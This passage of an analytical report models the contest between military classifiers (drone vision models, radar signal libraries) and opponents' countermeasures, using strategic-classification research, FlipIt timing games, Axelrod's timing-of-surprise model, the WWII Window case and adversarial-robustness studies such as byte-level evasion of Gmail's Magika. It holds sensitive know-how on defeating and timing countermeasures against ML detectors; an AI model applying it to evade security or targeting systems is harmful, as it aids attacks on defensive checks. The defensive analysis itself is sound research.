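The theorems fit best where one side's delay is mostly hardware. If a radar's owner needs a year to build a new transmitter and the defender can update its signal library in days, the defender is effectively the follower. If the owner only has to switch the radar to a mode it already has, the defender becomes the leader. For vision models against nets and decoys, a side probably still does better when its latest change responds to the other's latest change, but the theorems can't give the losses either side should expect.

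### Research since 2021

Other researchers have done little work on the case where the two sides adapt at comparable speeds. Five years after Zrnic and colleagues found that relative adaptation rates can reverse the roles of leader and follower, *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) still cites them for that finding.

The most direct challenge comes from *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025), which models many lenders and loan applicants who gradually switch to whatever has been working better than average. Moderate lenders accept sound applicants but also weak ones who fake their data. Strict lenders reject the fakers, but also reject sound applicants who haven't taken costly steps to look even better. When lenders adapted five times as fast as applicants instead of equally fast, the share of starting points that led to the lenders'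 least preferred outcome, with every lender moderate and every weak applicant faking, rose from 30% to 52%. In these runs 85% of applicants are sound, a good loan earns 20 and a bad one loses 50, so lenders average 9.5 per application in that outcome, compared with 17 if they all stay strict.

Couto and colleagues' equations suggest why speed hurts. At the start, many sound applicants haven't yet taken the costly steps, so moderate lenders earn more than strict ones. Fast lenders quickly become moderate, which leaves sound applicants no reason to take those steps and keeps strict lending unprofitable. Slower lenders give applicants time to adapt. Couto and colleagues think their result may differ from that of Zrnic and colleagues because their model has many competing lenders instead of one decision-maker.

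A military with one central model for all its drones is more like the single decision-maker, while Ukrainian units that choose their own software and copy whatever worked last month are closer to the lenders. The comparison is loose, because the trap depends on sound applicants changing their behaviour, and civilian truck drivers mostly don't adapt to a classifier. But it shows that faster updates can leave a group worse off when each member pursues short-term results.

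A slow or clumsy opponent isn't necessarily easier to deal with. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who learn from experience instead of responding perfectly. If they always have some chance of picking a response that has done worse so far, the decision-maker can keep making mistakes forever, even when a perfect classifier exists.

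Zrnic and colleagues leave out the time and data that fast retraining requires. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured both on real spam data with simulated manipulation. The team includes several researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology. As manipulation became more frequent, each round of retraining needed rapidly increasing amounts of time and new data. Their alternative, which was much less demanding, is a model that reads labelled examples along with each new case and adjusts its answer without retraining. It works on tables of numbers, so it isn't a ready replacement for a drone's vision model. It also still needs examples of how people manipulate their data, and a defender with only a few dozen pictures of a new net would gain little from 200 updates a month.

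## Update schedules as a game of timing

When neither side is much faster than the other, the defender's results depend on how long each model works before a countermeasure defeats it, and how long the defender then takes to replace it. The simplest model of this assumes that both times stay constant. Opponents need a time *A*, the adaptation time, to defeat each new model, and the defender then needs a time *D*, the update latency, to field a corrected one. Each cycle lasts *A* + *D*, and the model works for the first *A* of it, so:

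share of time effective = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

An adaptation time of two weeks is towards the short end of the estimates from Ukraine. It gives these results:

| Update latency | Calculation | Share of time effective |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 2 / 15 | 13% |
| 2 weeks | 2 / 4 | 50% |
| 3 hours | 336 hours / 339 hours | 99% |

Three hours is the U.S. Air Force's goal for the most dangerous threats.

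The share of time a model works depends only on the ratio of update latency to adaptation time. To keep a model working 90% of the time, the defender needs a latency of one ninth of the adaptation time, or about 37 hours here. Updating faster than that gains little. For example, cutting the latency from three hours to one raises the share from 99.1% to 99.7%.

If the times vary from cycle to cycle, the formula still works with the average of each, but a few slow updates can greatly raise the average latency. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,400 flaws in open-source software in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* and found that very long repair times weren't rare. Suppose nine out of ten model updates take a week and the tenth takes a year. The average latency is then 6.1 weeks, so the model works 25% of the time, compared with 67% if every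 update took a week.

### What the formula leaves out

The share of time a classifier is effective doesn't measure how often it fails. If both sides become four times as fast, the share stays the same but the classifier fails four times as often. Yun and colleagues found the same pattern in a model where attackers and maintainers race to reach each new software flaw. When they made new flaws, attacks and repairs all four times as fast, the number of open flaws was typically unchanged, but successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. For a drone unit, each failure could waste a batch of drones before anyone notices, and then require another round of labelling and testing.

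The formula also treats a model as either working or useless, whereas a defeated model in the heat-and-shape example still detects 20% of vehicles.

Another simplification is that *A* stays the same whatever the defender does. In practice, opponents might work faster if updates come faster, or stop trying if each countermeasure lasts only a few days. The formula can't represent either response because it doesn't include the money or effort each side spends. It also assumes that the defender waits for a failure before replacing a model, but a defender could release new models on a schedule without knowing whether the current one still works.

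### FlipIt

Computer security researchers have studied this kind of scheduling since an attack on the security company RSA in 2011. The company's own researchers developed a game about it, which van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, describe with a button for each player. Two players compete for a resource, such as a password. Pressing the button gives a player control until the other player presses theirs. Neither player can see the other's moves, and the only way to find out who had control is to press the button, which has a cost. Each player tries to maximise:

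benefit = share of time in control − cost per move × moves per unit of time

For a classifier, the defender moves by releasing a new model, and the opponent moves by introducing a new countermeasure. The penalty for a move is measured in time, so if the penalty is two weeks, a move is worth making only if it gains more than two weeks of control.

Suppose both sides move at regular intervals with random starting dates. The defender moves every four weeks and the opponent every eight. Each four-week gap between releases then has a 50% chance of containing an opponent's move. When there is one, it comes halfway through the gap on average and gives the opponent two weeks of control. The opponent therefore has control 25% of the time. In general, the faster side's share of the time is:

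1 − (slower side's rate) / (2 × faster side's rate)

This is 50% at equal speeds, 75% for a side that moves twice as fast and 95% for one that moves ten times as fast.

If the defender's cost per move, *k*<sub>D</sub>, is lower than the opponent's, *k*<sub>O</sub>, then in the Nash equilibrium the defender moves once every 2*k*<sub>O</sub> and the opponent once every 2*k*<sub>O</sub>²/*k*<sub>D</sub>. Costs of one week for the defender and two weeks for the opponent give the four-week and eight-week intervals above. The defender has control 75% of the time and its moves cost the equivalent of 25%, so its benefit is 50%. The opponent has control 25% of the time and its moves cost the equivalent of 25%, so its benefit is zero.

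In this equilibrium, the side with the higher move cost always gets zero benefit. If the costs are equal, both sides get zero benefit, even though each has control half the time. A defender that already has the lower cost gains by reducing it further, but not by releasing more often. If its cost falls from one week to half a week, it still releases every four weeks, while the opponent slows to one move every 16 weeks.

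It isn't obvious which side's moves cost less in a war. Hanging up a net probably costs less than retraining and fielding a model, so against nets the defender may well be the side that gains no more than it spends. If the opponent has to build a new radar transmitter, the defender's update is probably much cheaper.

### Predictable releases

The periodic result assumes that neither side learns anything about the other's timing. Van Dijk and colleagues then consider an opponent who learns, with each move, exactly when the defender last moved. A fixed schedule does badly against this opponent, who can predict every release date, move immediately after each release and keep control almost all the time.

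The defender can prevent this by making the gaps between releases random. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution, a release is equally likely on any day, so knowing the date of the last one doesn't help the opponent predict the next. The opponent's best reply is then to move at regular intervals, or not at all. If releases average four weeks apart and the opponent also moves every four weeks, the defender has control about 37% of the time, compared with almost none on a fixed schedule. Four weeks is the opponent's best interval in this example if the effort of each move is equivalent to just over a week of control.

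Adding a fixed wait before each random gap works even better. In simulations where the opponent's moves cost twice as much as the defender's, this raised the defender's best benefit from 0.50 to 0.72. The wait lets both sides move less often, which lowers their costs. Van Dijk and colleagues leave open which random schedule is best overall.

### When the opponent needs time to react

In FlipIt a move takes effect immediately, but a tank crew facing a new model needs time to learn how to defeat it. Suppose that the opponent sees every release and needs two weeks to develop a countermeasure, and that each release makes all earlier countermeasures useless. The model then works whenever the latest release is less than two weeks old.

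If the defender releases a model every four weeks, each one works for the first two, so the share of time effective is 50%. If the gaps are exponentially random with an average of four weeks, the chance that the latest release is less than two weeks old is 1 − *e*<sup>−2/4</sup>, or 39%. More generally, with an average gap *T*, the share is:

- *A*/*T* for fixed gaps, or 100% if *T* is no longer than *A*
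- 1 − *e*<sup>−*A*/*T*</sup> for exponentially random gaps

| Average gap between releases | Fixed gaps | Random gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 100% | 86% |
| 2 weeks | 100% | 63% |
| 4 weeks | 50% | 39% |
| 8 weeks | 25% | 22% |

Random gaps do worse than fixed ones because some releases come too soon and others too late. With a four-week average, 39% of the gaps are shorter than two weeks, so the defender replaces a model that still works. In the other 61%, the opponent defeats the model and then has an average of four more weeks before the next release. No random schedule with the same average gap can beat the fixed one, because extending a gap past two weeks gives the defender no extra protection.

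Random release timing therefore stops an opponent from planning around the next release date, but it doesn't slow down an opponent who waits for a release and then starts work on it.

Real adaptation times probably include both. *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, models an opponent who learns of each update only after a random delay but can then attack instantly. It shows how this opponent could still work out a fixed schedule. If the opponent finds out about releases in weeks 0, 8 and 20, the gaps of 8 and 12 weeks must both be multiples of the period, which suggests a release every four weeks. The opponent can then act on each release date without waiting to notice the update, so the defender in the model updates at random intervals.

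Suppose the opponent needs one of the two weeks to notice a new model and the other to find a countermeasure. On a fixed four-week schedule, an opponent who knows the dates can skip the first week, so the model works only 25% of the time. With random gaps, the opponent still needs both weeks, and the model still works 39% of the time. By the same calculation, the fixed schedule is better only if at least 11 of the 14 days are spent on work that can't start before the release.

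To decide whether to randomize its release dates, a defender would need to know how quickly its opponents notice a new model. If crews notice on the first day because more vehicles are being hit, random timing conceals little. If they usually take a week, a regular schedule lets them anticipate the change sooner. A regular schedule also lets opposing commanders predict how long a countermeasure will last. An opponent who defeats a model two weeks into a four-week cycle can plan an assault for the next two weeks, whereas a random release might come the following morning.

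### Making the opponent give up

Frequent releases can also make countermeasures not worth developing. In FlipIt, a player's score is its time in control minus a fixed amount for each move. An opponent who can't predict releases has control for at most half of each gap between them on average, so moving lowers its score once the gap is shorter than twice that amount. An opponent who knows the schedule can have control for almost the whole gap, so the defender has to release twice as often to make it give up.

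Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013), in *Mitigating Covert Compromises*, study opponents who see every defensive move but need time to complete an attack. For example, someone secretly reading another person's email notices a password reset at the next login, but may take days to get the new password. If the defender moves during the attack, the attack fails. They prove that the defender's best reply is always to move on a fixed schedule or not at all, and point out that this contradicts FlipIt's case for random timing. The opponent's best reply to a fixed schedule is either to attack immediately after each defensive move or never to attack.

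If every attack takes exactly *A*, a countermeasure that the opponent starts right after a release works for the length of the gap minus *A*. It isn't worth developing if that is less than its cost *k*. The conditions for giving up are then as follows, with *k* and *A* both set to two weeks:

| Opponent | Gives up if the gap between releases is below | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can't predict releases, and moves work at once | 2*k* | 4 weeks |
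| Knows a fixed schedule, and moves work at once | *k* | 2 weeks |
| Sees each release and needs time *A* | *A* + *k* | 4 weeks |

In the last row, a small change in the schedule could have a large effect. If releases are slightly more than four weeks apart, the opponent still develops countermeasures and the model works just under half the time, but if they are slightly less than four weeks apart, the opponent stops developing them and the model works all the time. The threshold is lower if the attack time varies. *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game* (2013), by the same three researchers, uses exponentially distributed attack times, and its formula gives a threshold of 3.7 weeks for the same average attack time and cost.

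The defender can drive the opponent out by releasing updates more often, but keeping it out is harder. Once the opponent gives up on countermeasures, the defender can save money by releasing updates less often, which makes countermeasures worthwhile again. The opponent then returns and the defender speeds up, so in many of these cases the game has no equilibrium.

The defender can break this cycle by publicly committing to a schedule and keeping to it. In one of Laszka and colleagues' numerical examples, where a unit of time in control is worth 1, a defender who hasn't committed gives up once each move costs more than 1.09, while one who has can profitably deter the opponent at costs of up to 1.93. In FlipIt's periodic game, a defender who announces its rate does best by deterring the opponent whenever the opponent's moves cost at least 54% as much as its own, so deterrence can be the best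 choice even for a defender whose moves cost somewhat more than the opponent's.

Routine changes such as seasonal drift may help keep a defender committed to its update schedule, because they don't depend on what opponents do. Laszka and colleagues include a similar constant pressure in their model, a large number of attackers who don't target this defender specifically and whose attacks arrive at a constant rate. If drift alone justifies updating a classifier every three weeks, the defender has no reason to slow down after the opponent gives up.

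Deterrence seems most plausible against countermeasures that are expensive or that hamper the opponent's own forces. Crews hang nets partly to hide from human pilots, so the nets can be worth their cost even if defeating a new model wouldn't justify it alone. If the extra cost of defeating the model is close to zero, the threshold falls to *A*. Updates at that pace already replace each model before a countermeasure is ready, so deterrence adds no further benefit.

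Costs can also change during a war. An army that can't afford a countermeasure in spring might have a large stock of it by autumn. *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags, 2015) identifies the assumption of constant costs and effectiveness as a limitation these games share.

### Players who learn

Most of these results assume that the opponent either knows the defender's strategy or can work out the best reply. *QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) tested whether a program could find the best reply by trial and error. The program started with no knowledge of the other player's strategy and received only the time of that player's last known move during the game. The paper proved that the program learns to move immediately after each of the other player's moves when those moves follow a fixed schedule. In experiments where the intervals between the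 other player's moves were random and exponentially distributed, the program settled on the best regular schedule, so learning didn't overcome the randomness.

The program also did 5% to 50% better against fixed schedules than Greedy, an older strategy that is given the exact distribution of the other player's gaps but looks only one move ahead. The opponent in these tests never changed strategy, which is easier to face than another learner. A program can also play far more rounds than would occur in a war. Quarterly releases provide only four examples a year, although a human analyst could probably spot a simple monthly schedule after three or four releases.

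The defender can also learn a good update interval without knowing how quickly attacks arrive, using the method in *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016). The method relies on the defender finding out about frequent break-ins. An air-defence unit might get enough of this feedback, but the owner of a strike-drone model often won't, and so can't easily tell whether a four-week interval is too long.

Another option is to time releases by how much the opponent could have learned. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) describes a defence that keeps a pool of models and replaces the whole pool with models prepared in advance after a set number of queries, since each query could be a probe. A drone force could similarly release a new model after a certain number of sorties, because opponents learn more from a week of heavy attacks than from a quiet month. But sorties are only a rough measure, since opponents might learn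 more from a single captured drone than from hundreds of flights.

### Partial control

*BG-FlipIn* (2025), an extension of FlipIt, explicitly assumes that neither side can control only part of the resource. That assumption fits a password, which is either secret or stolen, but a classifier is rarely either fully effective or fully defeated. It may still detect bare tanks while missing netted ones, or find 20% of the netted vehicles instead of 80%. With those rates, the advantage of fixed over random four-week releases shrinks from 11 percentage points of time effective to between six and seven percentage points of detection.

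An update may also remove only part of the opponent's advantage. *FlipLeakage*, by Farhang and Grossklags, models an attacker who takes over a system gradually and keeps some of that progress after each reset. The resets follow a fixed schedule that the attacker can see, as with Microsoft's monthly security updates and Oracle's quarterly ones. In the paper's numerical examples, the defender updates more often as the attacker gets faster, until the benefit of each update no longer covers its cost and the defender stops updating. Higher update costs also lead the defender to update less often and eventually stop. In an example where an attack takes 3.3 time units on average, the defender's best interval between updates is 0.87 units at a cost of 0.2 and 1.47 units at a cost of 0.4. At a cost of 0.7, the defender does best not to update at all.

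Retraining a classifier can also undo the defender's progress. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, found that simply retraining an image classifier on a new attack weakens its resistance to earlier ones. Opponents who kept their old camouflage nets could then switch back to them within hours, so their adaptation time for that release would be close to zero. The reaction-delay table assumes that opponents need two weeks to adapt to every release, so it is too optimistic if old countermeasures start working again.

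Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a standard that takes these problems into account. They assume that attackers never forget an attack, and require a defender to:

- keep errors on known attacks below a set limit
- keep errors on a new attack below a looser limit from the start
- bring errors on the new attack down to the stricter limit within a fixed time
- stay accurate on ordinary inputs throughout

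The fixed time caps update latency, and the looser limit controls how much damage the opponent can do in the meantime. The looser limit may be hard to meet. Dai and colleagues cite a test on a wide range of image attacks in which the best defence was right only 3.3% of the time against the worst attack.

Defenders can also divide control among several models. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends FlipIt to several resources and distinguishes attackers who must take all of them from attackers who need only one. Suppose a drone carries a heat model and a shape model with different weaknesses. The defender replaces each model every four weeks, and the opponent works on both at once and needs two weeks to defeat either.

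| Rule for identifying a target | Both models released on the same day | Releases two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Either model recognises it | 50% | 100% |
| Both models must agree | 50% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of time the drone can identify a target. With staggered releases, one of the two models always works, which is enough if the drone needs only one. But the two never work at the same time, so the drone can't identify a target if both must agree, perhaps to protect civilian vehicles.

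## Holding countermeasures and updates in reserve

The share of time a model is effective gives every day of a contest the same weight, but a short war may be decided in a few days. Suppose opponents need 90 days to defeat each new model and the defender needs 10 days to correct it. Over a long contest, the model works 90% of the time. But if the opponent finishes a countermeasure in spring and holds it until the first day of an autumn offensive, the model fails for the first ten days of the offensive, which may be all the time the opponent needs.

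An opponent with several unused countermeasures can bring out the next one each time the defender corrects the last. With *n* of them and an update latency of *D* days, the share of time effective in a war of *W* days is:

1 − *nD*/*W*, or zero if *nD* is greater than *W*

In a 30-day war where retraining takes 10 days, one stored countermeasure cuts the share of the war during which the classifier works to 67%, two cut it to 33% and three cut it to zero. The opponent doesn't have to develop anything during the war, so its adaptation time hardly matters. This assumes that every stored countermeasure works the first time and that retraining the classifier against one doesn't also protect it against the next.

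The drawback of waiting is that a stored countermeasure can become useless before anyone uses it.

### Stakes, stealth and persistence

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied when a government should use double agents, cracked codes and new weapons, given that using them risks exposing them. One illustration is a dice game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. On average, a player who acts on any roll wins $7, one who waits for a three or higher wins $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3. The best rule in this kind of game is to act whenever the stakes reach a certain threshold and otherwise wait.

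Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the idea to secret ways of breaking into computers. Their model has three main ingredients:

- the stakes, *s*, are what the owner gains by using the resource now
- stealth, *S*, is the chance that the resource still works in the next period if the owner uses it now
- persistence, *P*, is the chance that it still works in the next period if the owner doesn't use it

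The owner knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones. If the owner acts whenever the stakes are at least *T*, the resource is worth:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

Here *G*(*T*) is the average gain when the owner acts, and *w* discounts the future, so *w* = 0.9 makes a gain next year worth 90% of the same gain today. The first half of the equation covers periods when the owner acts, and the second half covers periods of waiting. Solving for *V* gives:

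*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and using the resource halves the resource's chance of surviving to the next year. If persistence is 0.1, acting every time is worth 3.5 / (0.91 + 0.045) = 3.66. Waiting for a three or higher is worth only 3.19, because the resource will probably be gone before a better chance comes. If persistence is 0.9, acting every time is worth 5.88 and waiting for a three or higher is worth 3 / (0.19 + 0.27) = 6.52.

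| Rule | Persistence 0.1, stealth 0.05 | Persistence 0.9, stealth 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at any stakes | 3.66 | 5.88 |
| Wait for 3 or more | 3.19 | 6.52 |
| Wait for 6 | 1.09 | 3.88 |

Stealth has the opposite effect, because an owner who can use a resource repeatedly has less reason to save it. With persistence at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7.

Waiting makes more sense when the stakes are occasionally very high. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of a resource with 0.9 persistence and 0.45 stealth should wait for a 16 or a 32. War is probably more like this second die, since one day of a major offensive can matter more than months of patrols.

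### Nets in a warehouse, models on a server

Both sides of a classifier contest face this choice.

| | Opponent's unused countermeasure | Defender's unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | What hiding from the classifier is worth today | What the extra detections are worth today |
| Stealth | Chance that the defender hasn't corrected the model by the next period | Chance that the opponent hasn't learned to defeat the new model by then |
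| Persistence | Chance that routine updates don't remove the weakness by accident | Chance that targets and sensors don't change enough to make the model obsolete |

A countermeasure has zero stealth if the next retraining is sure to remove it once the opponent uses it. Its persistence depends on the defender's routine releases. Suppose the defender releases a model every month, and each release has a 5% chance of removing an unused countermeasure by accident, perhaps because somebody added pictures of netted trucks to the training data. The countermeasure then has a 54% chance of surviving a year, and with the second die the opponent should save it for stakes of 8 or more. If each release has a 20% chance of removing it, its chance of surviving a year falls to 7%, and the opponent should use it immediately, however low the stakes.

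Frequent updates can help a defender even when nothing seems to be wrong, because they push opponents to use their best tricks early instead of saving them for when they matter most. This works only if the updates change what the model relies on, and a year of monthly retraining on similar footage could leave the same weakness in place.

How long a countermeasure stays secret once used also depends on how easily the classifier's operator notices a failure. Strike-drone misses often go unnoticed, so a crew can use the same net for months and gains little by saving it. Air-defence misses are obvious, so an opponent who finds a new way past the defences has more reason to save it for a major attack.

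When the defender releases an improved model, the opponent can see which vehicles survive and may capture a drone to study. Suppose the improvement raises detection from 50% to 80% for two weeks, until crews adapt. The defender can only choose when to use those two weeks. If a coming offensive will expose five times as many vehicles as an ordinary two-week period, saving the model is worthwhile as long as it has more than a one in five chance of still being useful by then.

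A model in reserve can also shorten the update latency. In the earlier 50-day example, a defender with a finished replacement could skip transfer, labelling, retraining and testing, which would cut the latency to the 29 days needed for detection, distribution and loading. The replacement has to rely on a feature the countermeasure doesn't disguise, such as shape when crews have learned to fake heat. Loading it onto the drones in advance would save more time, but the opponent could then discover it by capturing a drone.

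### Objections to the model

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that stakes are too vague to measure and that every situation seems high-stakes in a tense political climate. They add that future stakes usually depend on current ones, and that Axelrod and Iliev leave out the harm an owner may suffer after discovery. In their own model, if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the owner should use the resource immediately or never.

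This conflicts less with the earlier work than it seems to. Axelrod and Iliev also find that an owner facing constant stakes should act as soon as possible, because waiting won't bring a better opportunity. When Paulson and Griffin let the gains vary at random, the best time varied too, and larger swings favoured earlier use in one example and later use in another. But Paulson and Griffin picked the best time by looking back over each completed simulation, whereas a commander has to choose without knowing how the gains will change.

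A bigger problem for military use is that the owner can't control the stakes in either model. An army planning an offensive chooses the date, so it can finish the countermeasure, fit it to enough vehicles and then attack, rather than wait for the stakes to rise by chance. The side that expects to be attacked has to guess when to release its reserve classifier, and each false alarm could expose that classifier.

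Axelrod and Iliev also leave for future work the case where each side can use the same kind of surprise against the other, a situation that arose in the Second World War.

### Window and Düppel

Window was the British code name for metallised strips that produced false echoes on radar screens. The German radars that directed searchlights and anti-aircraft guns could not distinguish a cloud of strips from a bomber. In this report's terms, Germany was the defender, its human operators did the classifying, and Britain was the opponent.

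By early 1943 tests had persuaded Bomber Command that Window would work very well, according to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*. Britain still held it back, mainly because the Luftwaffe might copy it and blind British radars. Germany had the same idea, called Düppel, and also held it back for fear that the enemy would copy it, according to RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. Fighter Command, whose radars were at risk, objected to using Window until it saw evidence that a revised airborne radar could still work against it. Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command and was losing crews every week, wanted to use Window all along.

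The RAF first dropped the strips on the night of 24 July 1943, in the first of a series of raids on Hamburg that killed tens of thousands of civilians. Alfred Price, a historian of electronic warfare, calculated that the 700 or more bombers would have looked like a force of 11,000. According to Jack Furner, a former Bomber Command navigator, the RAF had been losing an average of about 5% of its aircraft per raid. It lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5%, in the first Hamburg raid, and 17 and 27 in the next two. At the old rate, three raids of about 750 aircraft would have lost around 110 bombers, twice the actual number.

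The advantage faded quickly. German operators learned to pick out aircraft by their speed, and fighter pilots began to hunt more freely instead of following strict radar directions. In mid-August the RAF lost 40 of 600 aircraft over Peenemünde, though moonlight helped the German fighters that night. Between November 1943 and March 1944 it lost about 600 aircraft, or 6%, in some 10,000 sorties against Berlin and other targets.

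Window fits the theory in some ways. Its stealth was low, so it made sense to save it for a major operation and then fly several large raids within days. Its persistence was higher than the British had reason to expect. German scientists had understood the principle for at least a year, yet their air defences had no countermeasure ready. The secrecy around Düppel may have contributed by keeping it from people who could have prepared a defence.

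However, the British delayed mostly because they feared retaliation, not because they were waiting for higher stakes. Axelrod and Iliev's equation leaves out retaliation, although Paulson and Griffin's would count it as a loss. Secrecy was too late to stop Germany from inventing Window, but British restraint may have kept Germany from using it. German bombers dropped their own strips over Britain that October, but by then Germany had few bombers to send and Britain had better radars. The year's delay therefore gave Britain some protection, but using Window earlier might have saved British bombers. Nobody can say how many, because Germany might have adapted just as quickly in 1942.

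Harris later described the same pattern for a series of jamming devices. Losses fell sharply after each new one and then rose as Germany found a way to counter it. This is roughly what an opponent with several countermeasures in reserve would hope for. Price's research is grounds for caution about such patterns, because an electronic system can fail for many reasons besides jamming.

### Radar modes saved for war

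Some radars have wartime modes that their owners avoid using in peacetime. The F-35 that failed to identify an SA-20 near Ukraine may have encountered one. Patrolling aircraft can't record a mode that is never used, so it is likely to remain effective unless a spy or a captured radar reveals it. Once the owner switches it on, every receiver in range can record it, so it is less likely to work again. Because the stakes are much higher in a major war than in peacetime, the owner has good reason to wait.

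German bombers used a related tactic in 1940, when the X-Gerät system guided them to British cities along radio beams. Hubert Langerfeld, the officer who set up the beams, told Price that his unit switched on false beams early to give the British something to jam. It usually switched on the real ones only minutes before the first bombers arrived. Price had long believed that British jamming worked, but the unit's raid reports recorded only four occasions when it did. Brief use can thus keep stealth fairly high even for a signal that anyone can receive.

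Breaking Defense reports that adversaries will probably activate modes, and even whole systems, that they have hidden from peacetime surveillance. Koslov, who set the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's three-hour goal, said in 2023 that "night two doesn't go well for us" in a war with China unless the response after the first night is fast.

Even if the wing meets that goal, the update can't help aircraft that encounter the new mode before anyone has recorded it, so it mostly protects those that fly later. China could also hold some modes back until the second or third night, making the wing start again each time.

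Peacetime results are a poor guide to this danger. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low, because the other side may be saving its best resources. A signal library could identify every radar encountered during years of patrols and still fail on the first night of a war, when the opponent uses signals it had held back.

Holding a mode in reserve for years risks losing it before it is used. Axelrod notes that if the yearly chance of losing a resource is constant, the risk of losing it between opportunities is higher in peacetime, when opportunities are far apart. A mode with a 90% chance of surviving each year has only a 35% chance of surviving ten years of peace. In a war with an opportunity every week, the same mode would have a 99.8% chance of lasting until the next one, though heavier surveillance would lower that. An owner who expects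 a long peace might therefore do better to reveal a mode early, for example to influence what the other side spends on defence.

### When many units find the same trick

Holding a countermeasure in reserve works only if everyone who knows about it refrains from using it. Suppose 100 brigades each have an independent 2% chance per month of discovering a net that defeats the classifier and putting it up. The chance that none does so in a given month is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. A general staff that wanted to save the net for an offensive would probably lose the surprise within weeks.

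Axelrod and Iliev's equation leads to the same conclusion. The more people search for a weakness, the lower its persistence and the sooner whoever can exploit it should do so. The incentives also differ within an army. A general's stakes vary from week to week, but a tank crew under drones faces the highest stakes every day and should immediately use anything that works, so orders to leave the nets in storage would be hard to enforce.

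This objection is strong for Ukraine, where crews copy whatever seems to protect vehicles and some units reprogram their own drones. It is less persuasive when weaknesses are hard to find. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study of hundreds of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, in which other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% over three years. Many people were looking, but there were so many flaws that they seldom found the same one.

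A vision model may have many obscure weaknesses, but crews in the field will mostly find the obvious ones, which they can exploit with nets, branches and mud. The countermeasures an army can save for an offensive are more likely to be those that few people know about or control, such as a radar's hidden mode or a change to a missile's flight software.

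## Whether a retrained model closes the gap

The timing models assume an update works as soon as the defender releases it, but a retrained classifier may not restore the lost performance. Stein and colleagues' retrained camouflage detector, for example, recovered less than half of its lost precision.

Suppose each release works with probability *q*, and each failure costs the defender another full update latency *D*. The defender then needs 1/*q* releases on average, so:

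share of time effective = *A* / (*A* + *D*/*q*)

If *A* and *D* are both two weeks, the share is 50% when every release works and 33% when half of them do. A defender who halves *D* by skipping steps gains nothing if doing so also halves *q*.

A retrained model can fail to close the gap because it has the same weakness as the old one, because it brings back errors that an earlier version had fixed, or because the sensor doesn't pick up enough to tell the targets apart.

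### Weaknesses that survive retraining

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and choose the right malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,130 files, ten of each of 113 types. With direct access to the model, they made it name the wrong type about 90% of the time by changing a few bytes. They then tried alterations built on one copy of the model on another copy with the same design but a different random starting point in training. With ten bytes changed, 35% still worked. The rate rose towards 90% as the researchers trained more copies on which to develop the alterations.

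The share that carries over is probably higher than 35% for a net over a tank. The altered bytes exploit quirks of a particular network, whereas a net covers the turret and tracks, which any vision model would use to recognize a tank.

Retraining on examples of the countermeasure should work better than retraining from scratch on the same data, and it partly did. Nasr and colleagues trained versions of Magika on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. These versions resisted small changes, but nearly every attack that altered more bytes than their training examples succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary files also fell, from 99% to 97% with 10-byte examples and to below 90% with 15-byte ones. A vision model retrained on thin camouflage nets might similarly fail against thick ones.

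*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested the effect of software updates on self-driving models more directly. The researchers designed a visual pattern to mislead one driving model, then tried it on a second model with a different architecture and on a further-trained version of that second model. The pattern worked every time by one of their two measures, and by the other it did about as well as a pattern designed with full knowledge of the target. However, all of these models used the same type of network to process images, which may be the source of the shared weakness.

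A replacement that works differently from the old model should be safer. Wang and colleagues found that alterations often carry over between similar hardened defences, but do so much less when the components share little robust behaviour. Hardening alone doesn't make a replacement different in this way. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that alterations made on hardened models fool other models more often than those made on ordinary models, perhaps because hardened networks learn to rely on similar features.

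These are averages, and individual cases are hard to predict. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a finding by Katzir and Elovici that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given alteration will fool an unseen model. This is a bigger problem for a general staff that wants to save a countermeasure for an offensive than for a tank crew, who can test one by using it.

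### Errors that come back

Engineers call an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. An update's effect on the error rate is the difference between two numbers:

change in error rate = share newly wrong − share newly right

An update can improve a model slightly overall and still introduce many new errors. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, looked for such errors in seven image classifiers that other researchers had hardened against small deliberate alterations. They treated each pair of models as an update, with one replacing the other. For each of 2,000 test images, they searched for an alteration that would fool each model. Even when the new model was more robust overall, for roughly 2% to 6% of the images the search found an alteration that fooled the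 new model but none that fooled the old one.

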